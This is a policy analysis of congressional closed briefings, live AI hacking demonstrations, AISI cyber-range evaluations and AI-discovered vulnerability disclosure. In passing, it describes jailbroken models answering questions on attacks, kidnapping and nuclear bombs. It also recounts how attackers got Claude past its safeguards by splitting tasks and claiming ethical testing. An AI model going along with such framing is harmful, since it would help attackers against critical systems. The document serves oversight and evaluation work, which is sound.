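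Anthropic had already accused three Chinese companies of using Claude to improve their own models, and had linked the accusation to its campaign for tighter limits on sharing advanced technology. So whoever set the agenda, the main subject was one on which Anthropic wanted Congress to act. The accusation may be entirely right, but at a public hearing the committee could have had Clark testify alongside someone who would lose business under tighter limits, and heard them disagree.

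On 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave committee staff two separate classified briefings. OpenAI was then releasing its own hacking-capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in stages. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* cites an aide who said the sessions covered the new models, their implications for critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House.

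Separate briefings let each company talk without a competitor listening, but they also prevented the two companies from correcting each other. Outsiders can infer little from the "classified" label about how much of the discussion had to be secret, because a classified briefing can cover both a company's own test results and government intelligence.

Companies also brief congressional staff away from Capitol Hill. In May 2026 an industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with executives from companies including Google and Nvidia, according to Sludge's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026). The aides included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Four days after they returned, two House members unveiled a 269-page draft AI bill. Most of the draft must have existed before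 the trip, so the timing doesn't show that the executives shaped it. The executives could still have influenced the aides' later work on the bill.

### A roundtable can be open

Anyone could watch the House Oversight roundtable of 16 April, at which Frost and Crane aired their worries, although AP's headline, "Lawmakers gathered quietly", makes it sound like another private session. In *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026), Rep. Eric Burlison's office advertised it as open to the public and livestreamed, and AP quoted members and guests by name.

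Burlison, a Missouri Republican who co-hosted the event, called it an "informal discussion" and invited members to speak whenever they liked, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). Dave Min, a California Democrat, said he feared "a revolution" if Congress didn't think about AI's effects properly. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told members that their constituents were relying on them, rather than companies, for protection.

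So a committee can drop the formality of a hearing without shutting the public out, and at least some members will speak frankly on camera. It is unclear whether an AI company would be as frank. The guests came from think tanks, universities, a manufacturers' association, the tractor maker John Deere and an advanced manufacturing firm. None represented a frontier AI developer, so nobody there had an unreleased model to protect or a security failure to explain.

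### Why both sides like privacy

The House Homeland Security Committee has said that closed sessions allow "more substantive discussions". An unnamed source said the sessions were closed because the topics were sensitive. According to the committee, Garbarino said in June that the roundtables had been "amazing" and praised members of both parties for taking part.

The first reason has some merit. At a televised hearing, members have a few minutes each and are strongly tempted to give a speech. In private they can ask basic questions without worrying about how it will look, which matters in a Congress with so little technical training. *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*, from the think tank German Marshall Fund, similarly argued that CEOs' prepared remarks do little for lawmakers who need to ask questions "without the fear of looking uninformed". Schumer's first forum banned questions,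 so it had all the drawbacks of secrecy without this benefit.

Closed briefings let companies speak more frankly. An engineer can admit that nobody yet understands a test result without the admission becoming a headline. The company also avoids producing sworn testimony, a transcript or video, any of which could help a competitor, a regulator or someone suing it. Anthropic had a particular reason to be careful in March, because it was in court against the government, which could have used its public statements against it.

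Privacy may also make people more willing to attend. Amodei didn't appear at the public hearing, while Clark came to a private session three months later. A chair who insists on public sessions may get fewer visits, or have to subpoena companies that would otherwise have cooperated. That is a decent reason to hold some closed sessions, although the committee never tested what a subpoena would have achieved.

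Garbarino's point about attendance is harder to assess, because the committee doesn't publish attendance lists for the roundtables. Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, missed Anthropic's closed session on 13 May, as did Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the two leaders of the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*. Ramirez's office said staff would summarize the session for her, whereas a hearing would have had a transcript she could read.

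### What Congress and the public lose

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and former White House adviser, told VentureBeat before the first Insight Forum that people can be more direct when they aren't confined to public talking points, but "there's no accountability for what's said". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, had already complained to Schumer about the Senate's closed briefings. It argued that if senators had identified risks from AI, Congress should record them and make them public.

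Some details of closed sessions become public, but the people who talk about them choose which ones. After the 13 May session, an unnamed aide said it had "reinforced the urgency" of giving federal agencies the most advanced American models. A second anonymous source called the session "productive", according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). Neither gave a success rate, described a failure, or mentioned a question Anthropic couldn't answer. The aide's opinion may be honest and correct, but readers couldn't compare it with what Anthropic's staff had said.

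The House briefings also seem to lack people willing to disagree, which even Schumer's forums had. At the ninth forum, technology executives asked the government to "make big bets on AI". Matthew Biggs, the president of a union for professional and technical workers, replied that this meant billions of dollars of taxpayers' money and that the spending needed strict oversight. Public accounts of the March, April and May company briefings mention no union official, independent tester or rival expert. Members can invite critics another day, but those critics won't know which claims to answer.

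### Which information really needs to be secret?

Some sensitive information does need to be discussed in private. Security researchers normally practise coordinated disclosure, reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker so that it can be fixed before the public learns of it. A company that described an unfixed flaw at a public hearing would reveal it to any attacker watching. But "sensitive" information includes much more than unfixed flaws, and the case for secrecy depends on what the company is discussing.

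| What the company tells Congress | Would publication help an attacker? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Details of an unfixed flaw, or code that exploits it | Yes, until users have installed the fix | Closed, and shared with as few people as possible |
| A working method for getting past a model's safeguards | Often, while the method still works | Closed for the method, public for the fact that one exists |
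| How often a model succeeds in hacking tests | Usually very little | Public, without naming vulnerable targets |
| How the company tests models and decides to release them | Rarely, apart from specific security arrangements | Mostly public |
| When an incident began, who noticed and what the company did | Rarely, once the victims know | Public, with victims' names removed if necessary |
| What the company wants Congress to do | No | Public |

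The committee took nearly all the facts in its November letter from Anthropic's public report, including when the company found the Chinese operation, how long its response took, what share of the work Claude did, and that Claude had sometimes invented credentials. Anthropic evidently thought it could publish these facts safely. A company that refuses to give a similar timeline in public should therefore have a specific reason, such as an ongoing police investigation.

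Companies have less reason to make policy requests in private. On 13 May, members of Congress and Anthropic's executives discussed America's lead in computing power, keeping advanced chips from China, the Pentagon dispute and the needs of water systems. The live demonstration may have needed a closed room, but most of this discussion didn't, and people affected by the policies had an interest in hearing it.

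It is harder to decide whether to publish the logs of an AI incident. Logs record what a model did step by step, so they are among the best evidence of what went wrong, but they may also contain working attack techniques and the victims' data. In August 2026, House Democrats complained that Anthropic had not released the logs from three incidents in which its models hacked outside companies, according to Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026). Anthropic could give the committee the full logs in private and publish a chronology without the dangerous details.

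Good reasons for secrecy are usually temporary. A flaw that was dangerous to discuss in April may be safe to discuss by July if its maker has released a fix and users have installed it. A committee could seal the transcript of a briefing and publish it at that point, but only if someone made a transcript.

### Summaries and two-part sessions

A committee can meet in private and still keep a record, as it does in transcribed interviews. For a less formal briefing, the easiest improvement would be to publish a summary.

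Congress has already tried releasing partial records. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, posted by Sen. Chuck Schumer's office, contains the guests' prepared remarks, which can't show how they answered any unexpected questions about catastrophe. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, at an April session on jailbroken models, whose built-in refusals someone has bypassed or removed, reporters received some of the research and members spoke to them afterwards. That gave outsiders some evidence to examine, but not an account of the whole discussion.

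A useful summary would list the attendees, the company's claims and requests, the documents it showed, and the questions it promised to answer later. In a hypothetical briefing, a company might tell members that software makers have fixed 900 of the 1,000 flaws its model found. If the summary includes that claim, a member who missed the meeting can ask about the other 100, and a software maker still waiting for a report can contradict the company.

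Summaries lose the exact wording, which would matter if someone later accused the company of lying. Staff for the majority might also leave out an exchange that embarrassed their chair or a friendly company. Staff from both parties should therefore agree on the text, and the company should be able to request cuts for security reasons but not to avoid embarrassment.

A two-part session would keep more of the exchange public. The company would first answer questions in public about its testing, its incidents and what it wants from Congress. If an answer would reveal an unfixed flaw, the chair would move that question to a closed session with a transcript. The public could still see what members asked and which questions the witness wouldn't answer in the open. The Senate Intelligence Committee has long used a similar arrangement for its annual hearing on worldwide threats.

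A company might call every awkward question sensitive, so the committee would need a staff member who could tell a real security risk from an embarrassing test result, and a chair willing to insist on a public answer. Some executives would probably still agree only to a private meeting. The committee may have to accept that to hear from them, but it can make a summary approved by both parties a condition of the meeting.

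## What can a live demonstration prove to lawmakers?

In a live demonstration, lawmakers watch a model perform a task or type requests to it themselves. Members who only read a summary of a closed meeting can learn what the company claimed, but they don't see the model work. The House Homeland Security Committee hosted two demonstrations in 2026, three weeks apart. Counterterrorism researchers ran the first in April, and Anthropic ran the second in May to show what Mythos could do. Members came away impressed and rather frightened, but what they saw supports much narrower conclusions than some of the later headlines.

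### Chatbots that don't refuse

On 22 April the committee invited all House members to a closed session with the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Department of Homeland Security research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. NCITE researchers Sam Hunter and Joel Elson led the session, according to Battafarano's *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on "Jailbroken" AI Risks*. Members of Congress and NCITE students typed requests about attacks and explosives, and the jailbroken models answered in detail.

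The presenters used American and foreign models and concealed the models' names, according to the Politico article in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). NCITE also gave reporters a comparison from its research, in which users asked an ordinary model and a jailbroken one to plan an attack that would harm as many people as possible at that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, and the jailbroken one gave step-by-step instructions.

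Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the jailbroken models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. Garbarino asked one to explain how someone could kidnap a lawmaker. He told reporters that it took less than three seconds to suggest ways to find the victim and the best places for the kidnapping.

The NCITE demonstration was good evidence that some AI models will answer requests that mainstream ones refuse. Members typed some of the questions themselves, so NCITE couldn't have rehearsed every answer. That makes the session more convincing than one in which the presenter picks both the model and the question.

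NCITE's session was much weaker evidence that the answers would work. A model can write a confident but wrong answer about nuclear weapons within seconds, and few members of Congress could tell that it was wrong. GAO had outside experts check the bomb advice in its covert test, but public accounts of NCITE's session don't mention a similar check, or whether someone could have found the same advice with a search engine.

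Andy Ogles said after the session that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access". He may well be right, but members couldn't confirm it by watching, because they didn't know which models they were using. NCITE had an obvious reason to withhold the models' names, since naming a model that will plan a bombing also advertises it. A confidential list of the models for committee staff would have solved the problem, and NCITE may have supplied one.

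### Mythos and the bank

Anthropic gave its demonstration on 13 May. Logan Graham, who had testified in public in December, led the briefing with Josh Tilstra, from the company's national security programs and policy team, according to CyberScoop. Bennie Thompson, Ogles and Delia Ramirez missed it. Ogles was already planning a hearing related to Mythos, so he and Ramirez would have to prepare from other people's descriptions unless Anthropic repeated the demonstration.

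Accounts of what members saw differ. A committee aide told reporters that they saw how advanced AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". Garbarino gave a more dramatic account in June, saying that Anthropic's staff told Mythos to find "a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts" and that it did so, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. He added that Mythos could also find and fix the flaw, "and it did".

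Both accounts can be true, but they support different conclusions. To steal from a bank, a hacker has to find a flaw, turn it into a working attack, get from the first computer to the one that controls payments, and move the money before anyone stops the transfer. The aide described only the start of this process, while Garbarino described the end without explaining how Mythos got there.

Neither of them described the bank. It was presumably a simulation, since Anthropic is very unlikely to have attacked a real bank in front of a House committee. The simulation could have been a careful copy of a bank's systems, including fraud monitoring, or a practice website with one flaw, built in an afternoon. It would be alarming if Mythos emptied accounts on the careful copy, but a competent student might manage the same thing on the practice website with free tools.

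The repair raises similar questions. If Mythos had just exploited the flaw, it didn't have to find it again to fix it. A useful fix also has to leave the rest of the software working, which requires testing. It is unclear from public accounts whether anyone tested the fix, or whether the flaw was a zero-day vulnerability or one that Anthropic had planted for the demonstration.

### How the story changed

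By late June, news reports had started to mix up the two sessions. Some said the kidnapping answer took 30 seconds, not the three Garbarino had given in April, and some credited Anthropic with the demonstration. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026), which retold a Punchbowl News article, tied the kidnapping plan in its headline to a demonstration of a single new technology.

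The April version is the better evidence because Garbarino, who had asked the question, gave it to reporters straight after the session. The committee's June statement also lists the sessions separately and credits the one on jailbroken models to NCITE. The simplest explanation is that Garbarino talked about both in one interview and other people conflated them. But Anthropic could also have shown members something similar in May, and no public transcript or recording settles the question. Any timing Garbarino gave was also presumably an estimate.

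What the demonstration proves depends heavily on who ran it and which model they used. A kidnapping plan from an unnamed jailbroken model would not be evidence about Mythos. If Mythos produced the plan, Anthropic's safeguards either failed or were off, and Congress should have asked which. Whether the answer took three seconds or 30 matters little, because response time mostly measures how fast a model writes.

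The News International's *It's scary* (2026) described the bank task, then a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and an attack that worked through web pages. Garbarino's quoted words don't mention the flaw or the web attack, but a reader could easily think members saw both in the briefing. The article also said Garbarino emerged "visibly shaken" from the demonstration, although it quoted an interview from about six weeks later.

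Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said at a June hearing that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command, had told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner was describing an internal security test, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. After The Economist quoted him, social media users treated the remark as confirmation that the NSA had been breached. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it had been a mistake to leave out caveats, because the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". The public still doesn't know what those conditions were.

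### One success, many possible success rates

Unless it was rigged, a successful demonstration proves that a model can do the task under the conditions in the room. It doesn't show how often the model succeeds, what each attempt costs, which defences it can beat or how much it adds to the tools hackers already have. Members need to know those things to decide how worried to be.

Rehearsals are the easiest way for a demonstration to mislead, because the presenter can show only a successful one. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. The chance that it fails all 20 independent rehearsals is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the presenter has about an 88% chance of recording at least one success. Members who watch only that recording will see the model succeed at a task it usually fails, even if everything the presenter tells them is true.

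Now suppose the presenter has never tried the task before and runs the model once, live, and it works. That is better evidence, but still weak. A common way to judge it is the one-sided 95% lower bound, which is the lowest true success rate at which a result this good would happen at least 5% of the time. For one success in one attempt, the bound is 5%, so the members might have seen a rare success from a model that fails 19 times out of 20.

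More successful attempts raise the lower bound quickly. If a model succeeds ten times out of ten, the bound is the success rate that gives 0.05 when raised to the tenth power, which is about 74%. This works only if the presenter reports every attempt, because ten successes picked from 100 attempts would not support that bound.

A low success rate isn't necessarily reassuring, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt costs $50 and one in ten works, a success costs $500 on average, which is very little to pay for access to a bank's systems. But failed attempts can alert the defenders, who may then stop the attacker. So members should ask what happens when the model fails, as well as how often it succeeds.

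A failed demonstration can be just as misleading. One failure in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%. The model may also have failed because of poor instructions, too little time or a broken network connection.

In April, Mythos became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that Mythos succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. If 30% was its true success rate, a committee that watched one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail. That failure could have reassured members about the most capable hacking model AISI had tested.

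A newer version of Mythos then completed the same test in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed that test, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* dates the AISI update that reported these results to 13 May, the day House members watched Mythos attack a bank. Outsiders could read about both of AISI's tests, but nobody has publicly described the bank used in the demonstration.

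Even ten attempts per version is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded nine times in total, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. Those 20 runs don't prove that the newer version was better, though it probably was, given what came later.

The choice of task can affect a demonstration as much as luck does. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built around real systems. The model solved 86 (38%), compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Without faking anything, a presenter could alarm Congress with one of the 86 solved challenges or reassure it with one of the other 140, and could get the same result every time.

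### A test that reports its failures

An evaluation is a planned test that measures how often a model succeeds, at what cost and under what conditions. AISI published a good example on 1 December 2026, after testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to find out whether models could discover their own way through a network with no planted route.

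AISI spent five months designing and building the network. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections. Each model started on a computer with network access but no login credentials, and had to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. AISI told the models this goal but gave them no help reaching it.

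Most of the details in the table come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| | Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos, 13 May | AISI's Zero Energy test |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | At least one, by Garbarino's account | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs |
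| Median time | Not public | 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Median cost | Not public | $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $429 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Target | "A bank", with no public description | A simulated company network that AISI describes in a technical report |
| Defenders | Not public | Automated protection on the computers, but no people or AI responding to the attack |
| Model's safeguards | Not public | Off |
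| Comparison | Not public | GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt |
| Setup errors | None made public | A router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended |

These results support a much stronger conclusion than one success would. By the same method as before, 12 successes in 12 runs give GPT-6.2 Astra a lower bound of about 78%, and 11 in 11 give GPT-6 Astra about 76%. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the bound to about 66%. AISI was probably right to exclude it, but readers can question that decision only because they know about the run.

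A live demonstration has to fit into a meeting, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours. The presenter must therefore choose a short task, show an edited recording or start the model the night before. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A presenter who showed only that run would make the attack seem to take about a third of the time and money of the median run.

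A router fault in AISI's test setup let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services directly. AISI had meant them to break into the outer computers first. The results are therefore strong evidence about what these models can do once partway into a network, but weaker evidence about whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. A similar mistake in a demonstration for Congress could easily go unnoticed, because members would see only that the attack worked.

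AISI also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards. But the network had none of the forgotten accounts and ageing software that make many real companies easier to attack. The NCSC thinks the network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

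The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do in this simulation, since better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. It is less convincing for attacks on a real company, because the missing defenders and the router fault made the task easier. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, was more careful, saying the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

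AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human hacker, so lawmakers can't learn that from its report. The report did include an older model, which gives some idea of how fast AI is improving. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, although it had solved 34 of Irregular's challenges. A committee that watched only its Zero Energy attempts might have concluded that it couldn't hack anything.

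Journalists can make mistakes even when a report is public. Mathur, for example, described Zero Energy as an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network", which was AISI's description of The Last Ones. Readers can find the correct description in AISI's report, but they have no such report to check for Garbarino's bank.

### Did the demonstrations change anyone's mind?

Members talked as if they had learned something. After the April session, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary" and said AI needed guardrails, according to Axios. Ogles called it "rather frightening" and said Congress was "light years behind". Garbarino called for testing and guardrails but said in June that AI development shouldn't slow down. He also told Punchbowl, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is," and said 95% of his colleagues didn't understand what was going on.

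These remarks show that the sessions made an impression, but not that anyone changed position. They come from members who chose to speak to reporters, all of them Republicans, and public accounts don't include their views from just before the sessions. Garbarino had been asking AI companies about hacking since November. The demonstrations may have changed his mind or given him a vivid example of something he already believed.

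Researchers could separate these explanations by asking members the same questions before and after a demonstration, such as how likely a model is to break into a bank without help and which policies they support. They would also need a comparison group that read a test report instead. If the demonstration made members more worried but no better at estimating success rates, a committee would want to know that before arranging another. Public accounts of the April and May sessions don't mention such a survey, so nobody can use those accounts to measure the effect.

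### Who benefits from the lesson?

The two sessions seem to have affected members differently. Members talked about guardrails after NCITE's session, while the committee aide talked about getting the best American models to federal agencies after Anthropic's.

The aide's conclusion was also good for Anthropic, which was still fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label. If more agencies used Mythos, Anthropic could gain customers and a strong argument against the label. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead civilian agency for protecting US infrastructure from cyberattack, reportedly didn't have full access to Mythos. Members asked about the label and CISA's access at the briefing, according to Government Executive.

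The aide may still be right. An agency that finds a flaw before an attacker does can fix it, and the aide worked for the committee, not for Anthropic. But a demonstration of a hack doesn't by itself show that wider access is the best response. Members could also have concluded that Congress should require tests before release, that agencies need more staff to install fixes, or that Anthropic should keep Mythos away from almost everyone.

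How a presenter arranges a demonstration can favour one of these conclusions. By Garbarino's account, Mythos robbed the bank and then repaired the flaw, so members saw both a danger and a product that could deal with it. If Anthropic had ended the demonstration once the accounts were empty, members might have spent more time asking why the company had built the model.

NCITE had interests too, since it studies how terrorists use new technology and benefits when lawmakers take that threat seriously. The main account of how its session worked comes from its own communications manager. Hunter called the trip the most impactful experience of his 20 years in the field, which suggests NCITE will want to do it again. But NCITE wasn't selling members the models it showed them, and it let members ask the questions.

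### What should a member ask the presenter?

Members of Congress can find out how much a demonstration proves without understanding the code on the screen. Most of the questions they need to ask have short answers, and a presenter who has tested the model properly should already know them.

1. **Who chose this task, and what else did you consider showing us?** The best answer is that someone outside the company picked it that morning. If the company chose it, members should ask how the model did on the tasks it left out.
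2. **How many times have you tried it, and how many attempts worked?** "It usually works" isn't good enough. The presenter should give both numbers and explain any attempts left out of the count.
3. **Are we watching this live?** If it's a recording, members should ask how long the full run took and what the editor cut.
4. **Which version of the model is this, and are its safeguards on?** A success with the safeguards off shows what the model can do. It doesn't show what a customer can get it to do.
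5. **What exactly is the target?** Members should ask who built it, whether anyone planted the flaw, and whether the model started with a password, a hint or a copy of the source code.
6. **Who was trying to stop it?** The answer may be nobody. If so, the presenter should say at what point a bank's security team would normally have noticed.
7. **What does one success cost, including the failures?** A price for the best run alone will be too low.
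8. **How would a skilled person do with ordinary tools, or with last year's model?** Without a comparison, members can't tell whether they are seeing a new danger or an old one with a better presenter.
9. **How do you know the answer is right?** This matters most for a chatbot that describes a weapon or an attack without carrying it out. Someone with relevant expertise should have checked the instructions.
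10. **What went wrong in your tests?** AISI could name a router fault and an interrupted run. A company that can't think of anything probably hasn't looked very hard.
11. **What do you want us to do, and would you make money if we did it?** The company may still be right, but members should hear the answer before they decide what the demonstration means.
12. **Will you give our staff the full test records?** With the logs of every attempt, someone who missed the meeting can check the other eleven answers.

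## What have hearings on AI-discovered vulnerabilities established?

Mythos apparently found and fixed a flaw within a single demonstration, but repairs to real software usually take much longer and depend on people outside the AI companies. The House Homeland Security Committee has held two public hearings on AI and software flaws since late 2025 and scheduled a third for 10 December 2026. Witnesses at the first two testified under oath, and the transcripts are public.

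### Two earlier hearings on insecure technology

In May 1998, seven members of L0pht, a Boston-area hacker group, testified to a Senate committee under online names such as Mudge and Space Rogue. They said they could make the internet unusable within about half an hour, which nobody tested. They also told senators that software companies had little financial reason to make their products secure, a claim that was easier to check and probably more useful. They could say this freely because they didn't work for the companies they were criticising.

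The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing in July 2018 on Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in computer processors that could let a malicious program read another program's passwords. Google researchers had told chipmakers about the flaws in mid-2017, and the companies worked on fixes in secret until the news broke in January 2018. Senators asked why the US government had found out so late, even though Intel had reportedly told some Chinese companies earlier. Under coordinated disclosure, the people who find a flaw and the companies that must fix it largely decide who else to tell. The question of who else to tell also arises when an AI company finds thousands of flaws at once.

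### From discovery to an installed fix

AI has made finding vulnerabilities much faster. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 an Anthropic model older than Mythos found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

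A model's finding is only a candidate until someone confirms that the flaw is real and judges how dangerous it is, because the model may have misread the code or found a harmless bug. Anthropic counted 37,966 candidates on 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. That rate is high, but it covers only about a sixth of the candidates. If Anthropic sent the most promising ones for review first, the rest will contain a higher share of mistakes.

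Validation is the first bottleneck. Anthropic said in May that human review was the step that limited how fast it could report flaws.

A model can find the same flaw several times, so someone also has to remove duplicates, which is difficult. Anthropic's total number of reports fell between October and November because it discovered that many were duplicates of its own findings, according to its *About this dashboard*. Some software maintainers had therefore probably spent time on the same flaw twice. The security company VulnCheck also found several cases where a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, perhaps because the maintainer had found the flaw independently.

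Anthropic then reports the flaw privately to the maintainer. By its November count, it had made 5,087 reports. It sent 3,225 of these directly and warns that they may include false positives. Its policy is normally to give maintainers 90 days before publishing the details, but it can allow another 14 days if a fix is close, or change the deadline in unusual circumstances.

A maintainer has to write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else, and release it. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, depend on a few volunteers. An article reposted on longform.social quotes Anthropic as saying that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked the company to slow down.

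A patch protects only the people who install it. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, cited a Verizon report on patching in his written testimony for the December 2025 hearing, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The report found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the vulnerabilities in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Attackers could begin mass exploitation of flaws on CISA's list of known threats in a median of five days.

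Patching hasn't kept up with reporting. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to a post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported about 3,500 more flaws and learned of 532 more patches, for a total of 629 patches. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the remaining reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are mistaken and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

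### What do the patching figures count?

Anthropic's best-known figure comes from 7 April, when it said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched. That included flaws that maintainers had only just heard about or hadn't heard about at all, so the figure is a poor measure of how quickly maintainers respond to reports, though it does show how much work remained.

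VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, uses Anthropic's public ledger. Each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the text of a report. When Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This lets Anthropic prove that it already knew about a flaw without telling attackers where to look. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

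| Count | Source and date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 99% unpatched | Anthropic, 7 April | Everything Mythos had found, whether or not the maintainer knew |
| 97 of 1,596 patched (6%) | Anthropic, 22 May | Reports to open-source maintainers, at all levels of severity |
| 75 of 530 patched (14%) | Anthropic, May | Only reports of high-severity or critical flaws |
| 202 of 26,153 fixed (0.8%) | VulnCheck, before its November count | Ledger entries marked fixed, as a share of all Anthropic's findings |
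| 629 of 5,087 patched (12%) | Anthropic, 2 November | Patches Anthropic knew of, as a share of its reports |
| 217 of 5,083 fixed (4%) | VulnCheck, November | Ledger entries marked fixed, as a share of those fixed or reported |

The last two totals are almost identical, so Anthropic and VulnCheck seem to be describing the same set of reports but counting different numbers of fixes. Anthropic may add a patch to its total before it updates the ledger entry, which would explain the gap. VulnCheck's 0.8% sounds much worse than any of the later figures mostly because its denominator includes candidates that nobody had reported. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the flaws in that count that Anthropic had reported.

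None of these figures measure how many users have installed a patch, and they leave out much of the work companies did on their own products. In May, Anthropic said the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos, included more than five times as many patches as usual.

### December 2025: the attack that used Claude

The hearing on 17 December 2025 covered AI, cloud computing and quantum computers in about two and a half hours. Logan Graham testified for Anthropic and Royal Hansen for Google, in place of the chief executives the committee had asked for. Coates also testified, as did Eddy Zervigon of the encryption company Quantum XChange.

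Graham mostly repeated what Anthropic had already published about the Chinese hacking campaign, but he spoke under oath and added some useful detail. He estimated that the attackers had used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. Anthropic detected them within two weeks of their first confirmed attack. It linked them to China partly because they kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. Graham also said the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques, and that Claude still needed human approval before it exploited a target.

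Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why detection had taken two weeks and how Anthropic could catch the next attack sooner. Graham gave a reasonable explanation for the delay: the attackers had hidden their connections, split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing ethical security testing. His written statement mentioned better detection tools, but he didn't say how much faster they would be, and nobody pressed him.

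Several other questions got no real answer:

- **What can the government see?** Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked what CISA and its parent department learn when someone misuses an AI tool for hacking. Graham said he wasn't familiar with the specifics.
- **Whom does Anthropic work with?** Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican, wanted to know which part of the Department of Homeland Security dealt with the company. Graham offered to follow up, but the printed record contains no reply.
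- **What rules does AI need?** Magaziner asked what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards. Hansen described Google's own security framework, which companies can choose to follow.

Graham runs a testing team, so he may not have known the answers to the first two. The committee could have asked Anthropic for written replies. The record contains only one written question to Graham, from James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, about AI safety in an era of quantum computing. Graham answered by repeating his recommendations.

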